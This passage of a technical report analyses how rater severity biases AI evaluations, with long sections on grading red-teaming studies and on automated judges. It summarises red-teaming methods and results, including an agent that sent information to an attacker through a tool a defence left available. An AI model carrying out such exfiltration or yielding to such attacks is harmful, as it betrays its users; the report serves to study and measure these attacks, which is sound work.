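Raters who skip outputs can break that condition. Suppose 40% of raters would give a disturbing answer a 1 and the other 60% would give it a 3, for an average of 2.2. If half of those who would give a 1 skip the answer, the average of the remaining grades is 2.5. Recruiting more raters makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on 2.5. The raters who skip also look more lenient than they are, because their lowest grades are missing.

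A *selection model* adds a second equation for the probability that a rater grades an output, which can depend on the output's quality or on the grade the rater would have given. It removes the bias from selective skipping if that equation is right, but checking the equation requires the missing grades. A developer would do better to record the reason for every skip and pay some raters to grade a random sample of the skipped outputs.

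Sending difficult cases to experts causes a different bias. The outputs they rate are worse on average, so their low grades make them look severe. A model that assumes one bell curve for all outputs will attribute much of the difference to the experts and overestimate the quality of the bad outputs. With no overlap and the numbers used earlier (five raters and 200 outputs on each side), it would again attribute 91% of the gap to the raters.

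Estimating each output's quality without a prior avoids this bias, as does giving the referred cases their own average. Both methods need overlap between the outputs that experts and other raters score, so the developer should randomly choose some ordinary outputs to send to the experts and some difficult ones to send to other raters. If the overlap contains only easy outputs, it can't show that experts are stricter on hard ones.

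### People who rate only their own conversations

In the PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies they received. Nobody else rated the same conversations. A user who gave low ratings may be severe, or may have asked questions that the models answered badly, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. The same applies to attackers who rate their own attempts.

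Comparisons between models are safer. Each opening prompt went to up to four models and the same person rated the replies, so that person's severity cancels out. But the conversation then continued with the model whose reply the person had rated highest. A weak model therefore got ratings for later replies only in conversations where it had started well, so averaging those ratings would overstate its quality. Comparing models on their opening replies avoids this bias.

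Comparing users is harder, but *anchoring vignettes*, which King and colleagues proposed in 2004 for international surveys, are a way to do it without shared outputs. Respondents rate their own situation and a few short descriptions of invented people. Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexican respondents, but the order reversed once King and colleagues used the vignettes to adjust for how each person used the scale.

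Suppose two chatbot users each give their own conversation a 3 and also rate the same two sample conversations, one poor and one decent. The first user gives the samples 1 and 2, and the second gives them 4 and 5. The first user rated their own conversation above both samples and the second rated theirs below both, so the identical 3s reflect different judgments of quality.

The method makes two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a vignette at the same level, apart from random error. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions on older English people's ratings of their cognitive and physical functioning. They rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for cognition.

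Either assumption could fail for AI ratings. A user may judge an unanswered question more harshly in their own conversation than in a stranger's, which would violate response consistency. Vignette equivalence is doubtful for harm, because raters may perceive different amounts of harm in the same text. If many raters rank the vignettes differently, equivalence has probably failed, but agreement on the ranking doesn't prove that it holds.

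### What the rater saw before

A rater's severity can also depend on the other outputs in the batch. Yeates and McCray cite evidence that examiners' standards are related to the performances they usually see. Suppose raters' cut-points shift by 30% of their batch's average quality. If one batch averages 1 and another −1, the gap between them will appear to be 1.4 instead of 2.

Outputs that both raters grade can correct this error if the evaluator mixes them into both batches. The first rater then grades these shared outputs 0.3 too low and the second grades them 0.3 too high, so the model estimates a severity gap of 0.6 and recovers the true difference. If the raters grade the shared outputs at the start, before their standards have shifted, the estimated gap is zero and the error remains. For slower changes, *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*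 lets severity vary over time, with each period's value depending on the previous one.

The previous output can also affect a grade, though the evidence from the odour ratings was weak. Suppose A is one point better than B, and each grade falls by 0.2 points for every point by which the previous output was better than average. If A and B strictly alternate, each A follows a worse output and gains 0.1, and each B follows a better one and loses 0.1, so the gap grows to 1.2 points. A fully crossed design doesn't prevent this if all raters see the same order, but giving each rater a separate random order does.

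### How many raters and outputs?

Most studies of this question treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead drew simulated samples from real datasets and kept track of who gave each rating. They created an ideal model, A, whose ratings came from the same pool as the human reference ratings, and a worse model, B, with some of its ratings changed at random. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to distinguish the two at the 5% level.

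The table gives their results when they altered 20% of B's ratings. DICES means DICES-350, and Toxicity is the large set of online comments that Mishra and colleagues also used. People rated those comments in batches of 20. "Accuracy" compares the most common label for each output with the reference, and "distribution error" compares the shares of raters who chose each label.

| Data and measure | Ratings needed, ignoring who gave them | Ratings needed, tracking raters or batches |
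|---|---|---|
| DICES, distribution error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Toxicity, distribution error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The sizes tested increased in large steps, so the ratios are rough. But the direction is expected, because when one person gives a hundred ratings, that person's severity affects all of them. Using a separate group of raters for each batch adds another source of variation.

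Pandita and colleagues recommend using more than the usual three to five raters per output, together with measures that use the whole distribution of ratings. In the table's conditions, the best number of raters for distribution error was 100 per conversation for DICES and ten per comment for Toxicity. For accuracy on Toxicity, one rater per comment was best.

The DICES result implies that 25 conversations are enough (2,500 / 100), which seems to contradict the earlier advice to spend money on prompts before raters. The result probably reflects how the simulation created model B. It added errors to B's ratings at the same rate for every conversation, so A's advantage hardly depended on which conversations were drawn. Real AI models are better at some prompts than others, and 25 prompts would be a poor sample of those differences. The simulation also concerns models built to reproduce human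 ratings, not models whose outputs people rate.

Pandita and colleagues leave sparse, overlapping designs to future work. Before hiring raters for such a design, an evaluator can simulate the grades it would produce, using plausible rater severities and a known gap between the AI models, and check how often the analysis recovers that gap.

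## Rating the results of red-teaming

In red-teaming, people try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can learn where it is weak. An attacker talks to the system, known as the *target model*, and a rater then grades the output, usually the whole conversation, on how harmful it is or how far the attack succeeded. The grade depends on how vulnerable the target model is, how skilled the attacker is and how strictly the rater grades. The attacker and the rater are often the same person.

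### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on Anthropic's models. The target models came in three sizes and four versions, from one with no real safety measures to one trained on human feedback. The researchers assigned attackers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had. After each turn, the attacker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most ratings were 0s or 4s, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time.

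Showing two replies per turn makes success more likely. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being harmful, a four-turn conversation would contain a harmful reply 19% of the time with one reply per turn and 34% of the time with two. This makes the 35% hard to compare with figures from other studies, though it doesn't favour any of the target models.

One of the main findings depended on which measure was used. The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with model size, but an automated harmlessness score showed that the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The program that produced this score was trained on the attackers' choices between replies, and Anthropic had trained those same models to score well on it, so the score was not a neutral measure of their harmlessness.

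Ganguli and colleagues later had three other workers grade each of 1,000 transcripts, half from each of two target models. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when grades of 3 and 4 were counted as successes and the rest as failures. Fleiss's kappa doesn't account for the order of the grades, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 counts as much as the difference between a 0 and a 4, and merging neighbouring grades removes many small disagreements. Among the reviewers alone, kappa for success or failure was 0.55. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.43 between an attacker and a reviewer, so attackers judged their own attempts somewhat differently from reviewers, but the kappas don't show whether attackers were more or less generous.

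### Target, attacker and rater in one model

For target model t, attacker a and rater r, a cumulative model of these ratings is

P(rating ≥ k) = logistic(v_t + s_a + e − c_rk)

Here v_t is the target model's vulnerability, s_a is the attacker's skill, and e covers anything specific to one attempt, such as a lucky choice of topic. Their sum is the conversation's harm level, θ, which the rater compares with their cut-points, c_rk. If raters differ only in severity, c_rk is ρ_r + c_k. A severe rater is one who reports *less* harm, as on Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech scale.

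Researchers have fitted parts of this equation to real ratings, but there seems to be no published analysis that fits all of it.

| Part of the model | Fitted to human ratings of red-teaming? |
|---|---|
| Target models, with one number per attacker | Yes, by Ganguli and colleagues, in a linear model |
| Conversations and rater severities, with shared cut-points | Yes, by Homan and colleagues |
| Target models, attackers and raters' cut-points together | Apparently not |

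The full equation combines these parts, and the worked examples below use invented values.

Homan and colleagues' data came from DICES, whose conversations began as attempts to provoke a chatbot. In *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) fitted a Rasch-type model to 36,400 ratings from the same source, after reducing each rating to unsafe or not unsafe. Asian raters flagged 39.1% of conversations and White raters 28.7%. Neither analysis has a term for the people who made the attacks, so a conversation's estimated harm level mixes the chatbot's vulnerability with the attacker's skill.

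Niu and colleagues also report that, in simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten raters had a reliability above 70%, compared with 62% for smaller homogeneous teams. The teams differed in size as well as diversity, and size alone might explain the gain. If the smaller teams had five members, enlarging them to nine with the same kind of rater would raise their reliability to about 75%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* treats each attack as a test question that the target model passes by resisting. The model has a robustness and the attack has a strength, much like ability and difficulty in a Rasch model. The chapter develops this approach through theory and simulation. The approach suits a fixed set of attacks that researchers can repeat on every target. But a human attacker improvises, so the strength of each attack depends on the person and on how the target model responds.

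### When attackers grade themselves

If attackers grade only their own attempts, skill and severity enter the equation only as a difference, s_a − ρ_a. Suppose attacker 1 has a skill of 1.0 and a severity of 0.6, and attacker 2 has a skill of 0.4 and a severity of 0. The difference is 0.4 for both. If the target model's vulnerability and the shared cut-point for "harmful" are both 0, and we ignore variation between attempts, each attacker reports success 60% of the time. Attacker 1 is better at eliciting harm but rates more strictly. The model predicts the same ratings for both attackers on every target model, so more attempts would not distinguish them. A developer who rehired the attackers with the highest self-rated success might be choosing the most lenient ones.

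Scale use is ambiguous in the same way. An attacker who gives mostly 0s and 4s may have closely spaced cut-points, or may make attempts that either fail completely or succeed completely. Both explanations fit the concentration of ratings at both ends of the scale in Ganguli and colleagues' data.

### Comparing target models anyway

We can still compare target models if each attacker tries several of them. For one attacker, the log odds of a given grade or higher are v_A + s_a − ρ_a − c_k against model A and v_B + s_a − ρ_a − c_k against model B. Subtracting the second from the first leaves v_A − v_B, the difference in vulnerability between the two models.

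| Attacker's skill minus severity | Success against A (v = 1) | Success against B (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 35% |
| −1.0 | 27% | 12% |

The percentages differ a lot between attackers, but both attackers' odds of success are 2.7 times higher against A.

Ganguli and colleagues apply this logic in a linear mixed model that predicts attack success from the target model's size and version, with an intercept for each attacker. They also controlled for how harmful the attacker's stated plan was and for the platform that supplied the worker, and their main results held with these adjustments. When success is self-rated, each intercept absorbs both the attacker's skill and their severity as a rater, but comparing target models doesn't require separating the two. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, so there is plenty of data to estimate the intercepts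 of the most active attackers.

The calculation assumes that an attacker's skill and severity are the same against every target. Skill may vary, because an attacker's favourite tactic may work on one model and fail on another. Severity may also vary if attackers grade relative to what they expected. After an hour of refusals, for example, they may rate a mildly rude reply as a major success. If attackers rated their success against the more resistant model B half a logit more generously, its estimated advantage would shrink from 1.0 to 0.5. Hiding the target's identity only partly helps, because attackers can often tell within a few turns that a model is resistant.

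### Adding a second rater

A second person who grades attempts by both attackers separates skill from severity. Let this outside rater have a severity of 0.2.

| Attacker | Skill | Severity | Success rate, own grades | Success rate, outside rater's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 55% |

The outside rater's severity affects both attackers equally, so the 0.6-logit difference between 69% and 55% is the difference in their skill. Comparing each attacker's own grades with the outside rater's shows that attacker 1 is 0.4 logits more severe than the outside rater and attacker 2 is 0.2 logits less severe.

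The outside rater needs to grade enough attempts from each attacker, but not every attempt. Ganguli and colleagues' re-rated sample had enough for only some attackers. If it had the same mix of attackers as the full data, it contained on average about 16 attempts from each of the 50 most active attackers and fewer than one from each of the others.

Ganguli and colleagues' automated score offers another way to separate leniency from effectiveness, because the same program scored every attacker. They used the score to rank attackers by effectiveness. They also fitted a version of their model that predicted self-rated success from the score, again with an intercept for each attacker. A high intercept in this version means that the attacker claimed more success than the score would predict. This is a rough measure of leniency, because the score misses some harm. They used this version to check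 their main results, not to study how attackers graded themselves.

Attackers may also rate their own attempts more or less severely than other people's, because they know what they were aiming for and may want to look good. A developer could measure this difference by having attackers grade one another's attempts as well as their own.

### Where success begins

Red-teaming studies usually summarise grades as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that count as successes, which requires a cut-off for success. Suppose two raters grade outputs with a harm level of 0, and their cut-points for "harmful" are 0.5 and −0.5. The first rater calls 38% of the outputs harmful (logistic(−0.5)), and the second calls 62% harmful (logistic(0.5)).

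For a safer model whose outputs lie at −3, the same two raters would report success rates of 3% and 8%. The gap is much smaller in percentage points, but the second rate is still more than twice the first. So when attacks rarely succeed, anyone claiming that a new safety measure halved the success rate needs evidence that the raters and the cut-off stayed the same.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to an automated evaluator. Wan and colleagues then ran two automated attacks on two older Llama models and applied eight evaluators to the same 2,080 responses. One evaluator's success rate for the weaker attack fell from 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more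 out of 5 as successes to 1.3% when they counted only 5s. Another evaluator scored from 0 to 10, and its success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whichever cut-off they used, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10.

The evaluators also differed on which model was weaker. One classifier gave a success rate of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A difference in the classifiers' severity alone would not reverse the order of two models with equally varied outputs. Wan and colleagues traced the reversal to the kinds of output each classifier got wrong. The first missed many of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation, while the second flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned weapons. Adjusting each classifier's cut-off would not have fixed either problem.

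These evaluators were programs, so the results show how much a criterion can matter but not how much human raters differ. The first author alone supplied the human reference labels, and her written guideline set different standards for different requests. Steps for weapons or hacking counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. A rater who applied one standard to everything would look severe on some topics and lenient on others. Wan and colleagues add that a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge may be unable to tell whether an output is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues had the same worry about crowdworkers who asked for dangerous technical instructions.

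In *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ask when red-teaming figures can support comparisons between systems. According to the Stanford chapter, which draws on later work by Chouldechova and colleagues, such comparisons require that studies count the same thing and that the judge make errors at the same rate for every system.

Red-teaming results are comparable only if they count tries in the same way. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Similarly, a human attacker who makes ten attempts and reports only the best one will look more skilled than a colleague who reports every attempt.

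The condition about errors is stricter than it seems. If a share α of attempts truly succeeds, the expected success rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Suppose the true success rate α is 5% and raters flag 90% of harmful outputs. The reported success rate will be 6.4% if the false positive rate is 2%, and 10.2% if it is 6%, so two equally safe models could look quite different. In a cumulative model, even a rater with fixed cut-points will have error rates that vary with the harm level of the outputs. If "harmful" is defined as a harm level above 0 and the rater's cut-point is exactly 0, the rater will flag 5% of outputs at −3 and 27% of outputs at −1, though none of them are harmful by that definition. The higher rate reflects that the second set is closer to harmful, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful outputs.

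### Levels of harm

A single cut-off also treats all failures as equally severe. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, model A produces 30 moderately harmful outputs and one extremely harmful one, while model B produces five moderately harmful outputs and six extremely harmful ones. The attack success rate is 31% for A and 11% for B if any harm counts, but 1% and 6% if only extreme harm counts. A scale with several levels preserves these differences in severity.

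*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes such a scale for agents, AI systems that can act through tools such as email and file storage. The scale grades the worst thing the agent did under attack and ignores what the agent said.

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| 2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only the user |
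| 3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only the user |
| 4 | Affected another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Gave someone extra access or powers |
| 6 | Completed a chain of increasingly harmful actions |

In one test, a defence that removed dangerous tools cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 40% to zero. But in one episode the agent still reached level 4 by sending information to the attacker through a tool that the defence left in place. The benchmark's own check missed this because it covered only the expected route.

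Owiredu-Ashley also reports that another defence lowered the success rate from 48% to 40% while making the worst outcomes more common. The evidence for that increase is weak. Episodes at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three, out of about 50 in each condition, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time.

A rule-based program and three language models assigned the grades, with no human raters. The language models agreed closely (an alpha of 0.91), but all three gave a 4 to every chain of actions that the program had put at level 6. In effect, their cut-point for the top category was far too high, and their high agreement made this hard to see.

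Written rules leave raters less room to differ, but they also fix an order of severity that people might dispute. On this scale, sharing a trivial note with an outsider counts as worse than permanently deleting the user's files. As with other ordinal grades, a developer would do better to report the share of attempts at each level than an average grade.

### STAR: choosing raters and settling disputes

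*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) changed how Google DeepMind collected ratings instead of adjusting them afterwards. Attackers received detailed instructions that named a rule to break and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. Two other people graded each of the 8,360 dialogues on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their grades. Medical professionals and fact-checkers graded the dialogues in their fields. For attacks on a demographic group, the plan was to use raters from that group.

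This design separates attacking from grading, so an attacker's severity does not affect the final grade. Many participants did both jobs (at least 198 of the 313, by one of the paper's two inconsistent sets of counts), though never on the same dialogue. One could therefore use their grades for other people's dialogues to estimate how severely they assessed their own attacks.

Raters from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For other raters, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The same table gives 41% for these other raters on both hate speech and stereotypes, so their combined figure should also be 41%. The gap between the groups is therefore probably closer to five points than to 15. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% versus 41%) but not for stereotypes.

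Matching raters to the targeted group means deciding whose cut-points should count. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group recognise indirect references and "positive" stereotypes that others miss, and that they can judge more legitimately what is offensive to their group. This is a good argument for using their grades to decide whether a particular output is acceptable. But full matching would give each targeted group its own panel of raters, so a higher success rate for one group could come from the target model or from the raters. Raters from outside the targeted group supplied 38% of the ratings in these dialogues, which provides some overlap between panels. Weidinger and colleagues report that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-White women. Before attributing this to the model, an analyst should check that it holds after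 adjusting for differences between raters.

When two raters' grades were at least two steps apart, a third rater read both explanations and the dialogue, then graded the dialogue too. The reasons these third raters gave showed that some disputes were about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes breaks the rule. A developer can settle that question by rewriting the rule, but not by adjusting the grades statistically.

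Arbitration does little to correct a steady difference in severity, because a rater who is always one step harsher than their partner never triggers it. The two can even disagree about the verdict without triggering it, since "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart. The arbitrator's grade also depends on the explanations they have just read, so modelling it as a third independent rating would overstate the evidence.

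### NIST's pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected ratings from both red-teamers and annotators in a pilot of its evaluation programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how five organisations submitted seven applications for tests on television spoilers, meal planning and travel. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their guardrails, for example by revealing how a series ends. According to NIST (2025), they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded and how obvious the successes were. Trained annotators separately judged whether the application had violated a guardrail.

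The annotators found this hard to judge. Across the red-teaming and the pilot's other tests, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. After a calibration step, the counts were 49 "yes" and 218 "no", so "yes" fell from 29% to 18% of the definite answers. But the calibrated table has far fewer labels, so the fall may partly reflect which labels remained.

NIST uses *measurement trees* to combine the labels and questionnaire answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The trees summarise the data level by level, for instance by taking averages. In the three published examples, the red-teaming score based on annotators' labels was higher than the one based on the attackers' own answers (3.52 against 2.24 for the travel application). This doesn't show that either group was more severe, because the two scores come from different questions.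 Averaging labels also doesn't adjust for who gave them. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) say in *Branching Out* that until the trees can represent uncertainty, they are better for describing AI models than for comparing them.

A rater model looks feasible for these data. Four annotators gave 964 risk assessments of 508 dialogues, an average of 1.9 per dialogue, so at least some dialogues had more than one annotator. If that overlap connects all four annotators, the labels should be enough to estimate their severities fairly precisely. Linking these labels to the red-teamers' own reports would also give estimates of the red-teamers' severities, but NIST would first need to ask both groups the same question about the same attempt.

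## Grading AI outputs: does adjusting for raters change the ranking?

Evaluators usually grade outputs in order to rank the AI models that produced them, so a rater model is most useful if it ranks those AI models more accurately than raw averages do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a striking change in ranking from their reanalysis of ratings that OpenAI had collected while training language models to summarise text. Raters had graded summaries of news articles on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality.

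### A new order for 19 sources of summaries

The summaries came from 19 sources. One was the human-written summary, another, lead-3, copied the article's first three sentences, and the other 17 were language models that differed in size, training or settings. Four of the language models matter most here. T5 (11 billion parameters) and a "supervised news model" (6.7 billion) learned to imitate human-written news summaries. A "large feedback model" (6.7 billion) and a "small feedback model" (1.3 billion) learned from people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

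| Analysis | Leading language models, best first |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | T5, supervised news model, large feedback model |
| Rasch model without raters | T5, large feedback model |
| Rasch model with raters | Both feedback models, then T5 and the supervised news model |

After adjusting for raters, summaries from the two feedback models also moved above the human-written ones. A developer who trusted this result would choose a model with 1.3 billion parameters over one with 11 billion.

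The 15 raters differed, and their weighted kappas were only 0.31 to 0.50. Raters R02, R06 and R08 were consistently lenient, while R04, R10 and R12 were mostly severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the raters who graded the large feedback model were severe with it, and that R10, the most unusual rater, kept to the middle of the scale. They conclude that some sources look good in the raw averages only because lenient raters graded them.

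### Do the separate fits share a zero point?

That explanation fits poorly with how OpenAI collected the ratings. According to the paper, most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater who does this lowers every source's average by about the same amount, so raw averages should already be fair. Even if a rater one full point harsher than the rest supplied 10% of one source's grades and 15% of another's, the comparison would shift by only 0.05 points. The paper doesn't show that lenient raters supplied a larger share of the grades for T5 than for the feedback models.

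The larger problem is fitting each source separately, because each fit has its own zero point. Suppose the raters of source A have severities of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the raters of source B have severities of 0, 0.5 and 1. If each fit sets its raters' average severity to zero, B's raters are also estimated at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the estimated quality of every summary from B falls by 0.5. The fit corrects for differences among B's raters but not for their higher average severity, so the comparison with A is still unfair.

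Separate fits of this kind therefore can't raise a source's estimated quality to make up for severe raters. Setting the average *quality* to zero in each fit wouldn't help either, because all 19 sources would then tie. The paper doesn't report how the zero point was set.

Unused grades can also move the zero point. A rater who uses the whole seven-point scale might have thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which average zero. If a good source never gets less than a 4, its grades provide information about only the top three thresholds. Software that drops the unused grades and centres the remaining thresholds will turn 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 into −1, 0 and 1, and lower the source's quality estimates by 1.5 logits. This could easily have happened here, since most of the raters seldom used the low grades.

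A separate fit for each source also uses only a small part of the overlap between raters. More than one rater graded 371 of the summaries. If each of these had been graded by two raters, with the overlap spread evenly, each rater would share about 49 summaries with others. With a residual of 0.8 points per grade, as in the earlier examples, a joint fit would then estimate the gap between two raters with a standard error of about 0.23 points. A single source has only about 20 of the shared summaries, or two or three per rater, so the standard error would rise to about 1 point.

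The large feedback model had already overtaken the supervised news model in the Rasch model without raters, so rater severity can't explain that change. The two Rasch models also differ in how they treat the criteria. The one without raters gives each criterion its own thresholds, while the one with raters gives each rater a single set for all four criteria. Sharing thresholds across criteria is doubtful for this rubric, because only accuracy leaves little room for a 6. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the accuracy grade to 5, and a summary with no errors or misleading implications gets a 7.

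Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint model with a term for each source, but a joint analysis doesn't need those terms. An analyst could give each summary its own quality parameter, estimate each rater's severity from all the sources together, and then average the quality estimates by source. All 19 averages would then have the same zero point. With so little overlap, estimating one severity per rater would be safer than estimating a full set of thresholds for each.

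Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish rightly call their results a "proof-of-concept" and ask for a larger study to confirm them. Their analysis shows that the choice of statistical model can change the order of the sources, but it gives little reason to prefer the new order to the old one.

### Two experts and one programming tutor

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues studied ratings with much better overlap. Students on a university C++ course had asked CodeHelp, a tutor built on a language model, for help with an assignment. Two experts each graded all 249 exchanges on five criteria, such as whether the tutor had identified the student's mistake. They answered "yes", "partial" or "no" on four of the criteria, and the researchers counted "partial" as "no".

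The experts' estimated severities were −0.036 and 0.036 logits, so the more lenient expert's odds of saying "yes" were only about 7% higher. This gap is much smaller than the twelvefold one among Niu and colleagues' safety raters, probably in part because the tutoring experts had trained together, discussed 20 practice exchanges and met again halfway through.

Experts who are similarly severe overall can still disagree about individual exchanges. Shin and colleagues report low to moderate kappas, which they attribute partly to how unevenly the experts used "yes" and "no". A single severity for each expert also averages out differences between questions. The first expert was more generous about whether the tutor had located the mistake (54% "yes" against 48%) but stricter about its suggested next steps (83% against 87%).

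The study included only one tutor, so it could not show a change in the ranking of tutors. It did rank the criteria, but the published figures for that ranking conflict.

| Criterion | "Yes" from expert 1 | "Yes" from expert 2 | Model's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 53% | 51% | 19% |
| Locates the mistake | 54% | 48% | 18% |
| Gives guidance | 41% | 39% | 50% |
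| Guidance is accurate | 89% | 88% | 82% |
| Next steps are correct | 83% | 87% | 81% |

The experts answered "no" most often on the guidance criterion, but in the model's estimates, diagnosing the mistake is by far the hardest criterion. Shin and colleagues base their main conclusion on the model's order and don't explain why it differs from the experts' raw answers.

Adjusting for raters can't be the explanation, because a plain Rasch model keeps the raw order when both experts grade everything. The last column assumes an average exchange in which the student supplied too little information, which the model accounts for with an extra term. But when the student supplies enough, the probability of identifying the mistake rises only from 19% to about 22%. A posterior predictive check comparing simulated and actual "yes" rates would probably have exposed the problem.

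### Where rankings moved and where they didn't

The report's other cases also give mixed results. Some of them concern automated judges, and not all of the adjustments were for severity.

| Study | What the researchers ranked | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|
| Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | Sources of news summaries | Yes, but the separate fits may not share a zero point |
| *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* | Translation systems | Yes, but a human translation came last after standardising |
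| Katoch and colleagues | Language models, judged by GPT-4 | Yes, for about one pair in ten, after corrections for position, length and self-preference |
| Huang and colleagues | Teams' product proposals | No; every rater had graded every team |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | Automated essay graders, by agreement with human scores | Not by more than chance could produce |

Every rater graded every product proposal, so differences in severity cancel out. We therefore can't use these ratings to estimate how often adjustment would change the ranking when each rater grades only some of the outputs, which is the design most evaluators use.

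None of these studies includes a case where uneven assignment of human raters produced a wrong ranking, a joint model corrected it, and independent evidence indicated that the corrected ranking was better. The example of raters L and S showed that such cases are possible, but these studies don't show how common they are.

Researchers could test this by deleting some grades from a complete set. Huang and colleagues' four raters all graded the same 148 teams. Researchers could keep mostly the harshest rater's grades for half of the teams and mostly the most lenient rater's for the other half, then check whether a rater model recovers the original ranking better than raw averages do. Repeating this with different amounts of overlap between raters would show how much overlap an adjustment needs before it helps.

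### Automated graders beside human ones

Language models now grade many AI outputs, and an analyst can treat them as additional raters. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework for this. It uses a cumulative model with shared cut-points, a shift for each grader and a term for each AI model. One analysis can then estimate both how lenient an automated grader is and which AI model is better. All the paper's data are simulated, so its examples demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real graders.

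When there are several human and several automated graders, the framework pulls each grader's shift towards the average for its own kind. That makes sense if automated graders as a group are harsher than people. The researchers tested this on an example with three of each, using data simulated without such groups. As expected, this version predicted the grades about as well as a simpler one without the groups.

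The framework can also show how much of the disagreement behind a low agreement statistic is due to leniency. In one example, people consistently gave higher grades than an automated grader did, and Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues simulated the grades again without each grader's shift towards higher or lower grades, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement in that example came from a difference in leniency.

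A grader's overall leniency can't change the ranking if every grader sees every output, but a bias towards particular AI models can. To look for *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to favour outputs from its own model family, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each pairing of grader and AI model. Suppose a grader from family A puts model A 1.2 logits ahead of model B, and a grader from family B puts model A only 0.2 logits ahead. The difference of 1.0 is the sum of the two graders' self-preferences, but we can't tell from their grades alone how much comes from each.

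| Self-preference of grader A | Self-preference of grader B | Model A's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Human grades can show which row is correct if the graders favor neither model. If the graders put A ahead by 0.7, the middle row is correct.

### Correcting a judge with a few human grades

Bridge, a method that Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose, gives human and automated graders separate cut-points. It assumes that people respond to a latent score for each output, and that the automated judge responds to a distorted version of the same score:

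judge's score = β × human score + effects of features such as length

The first step in fitting the model is to obtain the judge's probability of giving each grade, either directly from the language model or by asking it to grade the same output 50 times. The second is to find the latent scores and cut-points that best reproduce those probabilities. An ordinal regression then predicts the available human grades from the judge's latent scores.

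They tested six judges on two sets of human ratings. BigGen Bench has grades from 1 to 5 for 2,780 responses, and the Chatbot Arena sample has 5,000 comparisons between two responses. With 20 to 320 human labels for fitting, the judges corrected with Bridge predicted people's ratings better than the uncorrected judges did. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the uncorrected judges, and Bridge clearly beat the regression only on BigGen Bench.

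This version of Bridge used no features, so it can't change how a judge's latent scores rank individual responses, as long as β is positive. It only stretches the scale and moves the cut-points. That is useful when a judge's grade has to mean the same as a person's, such as when there is a pass mark.

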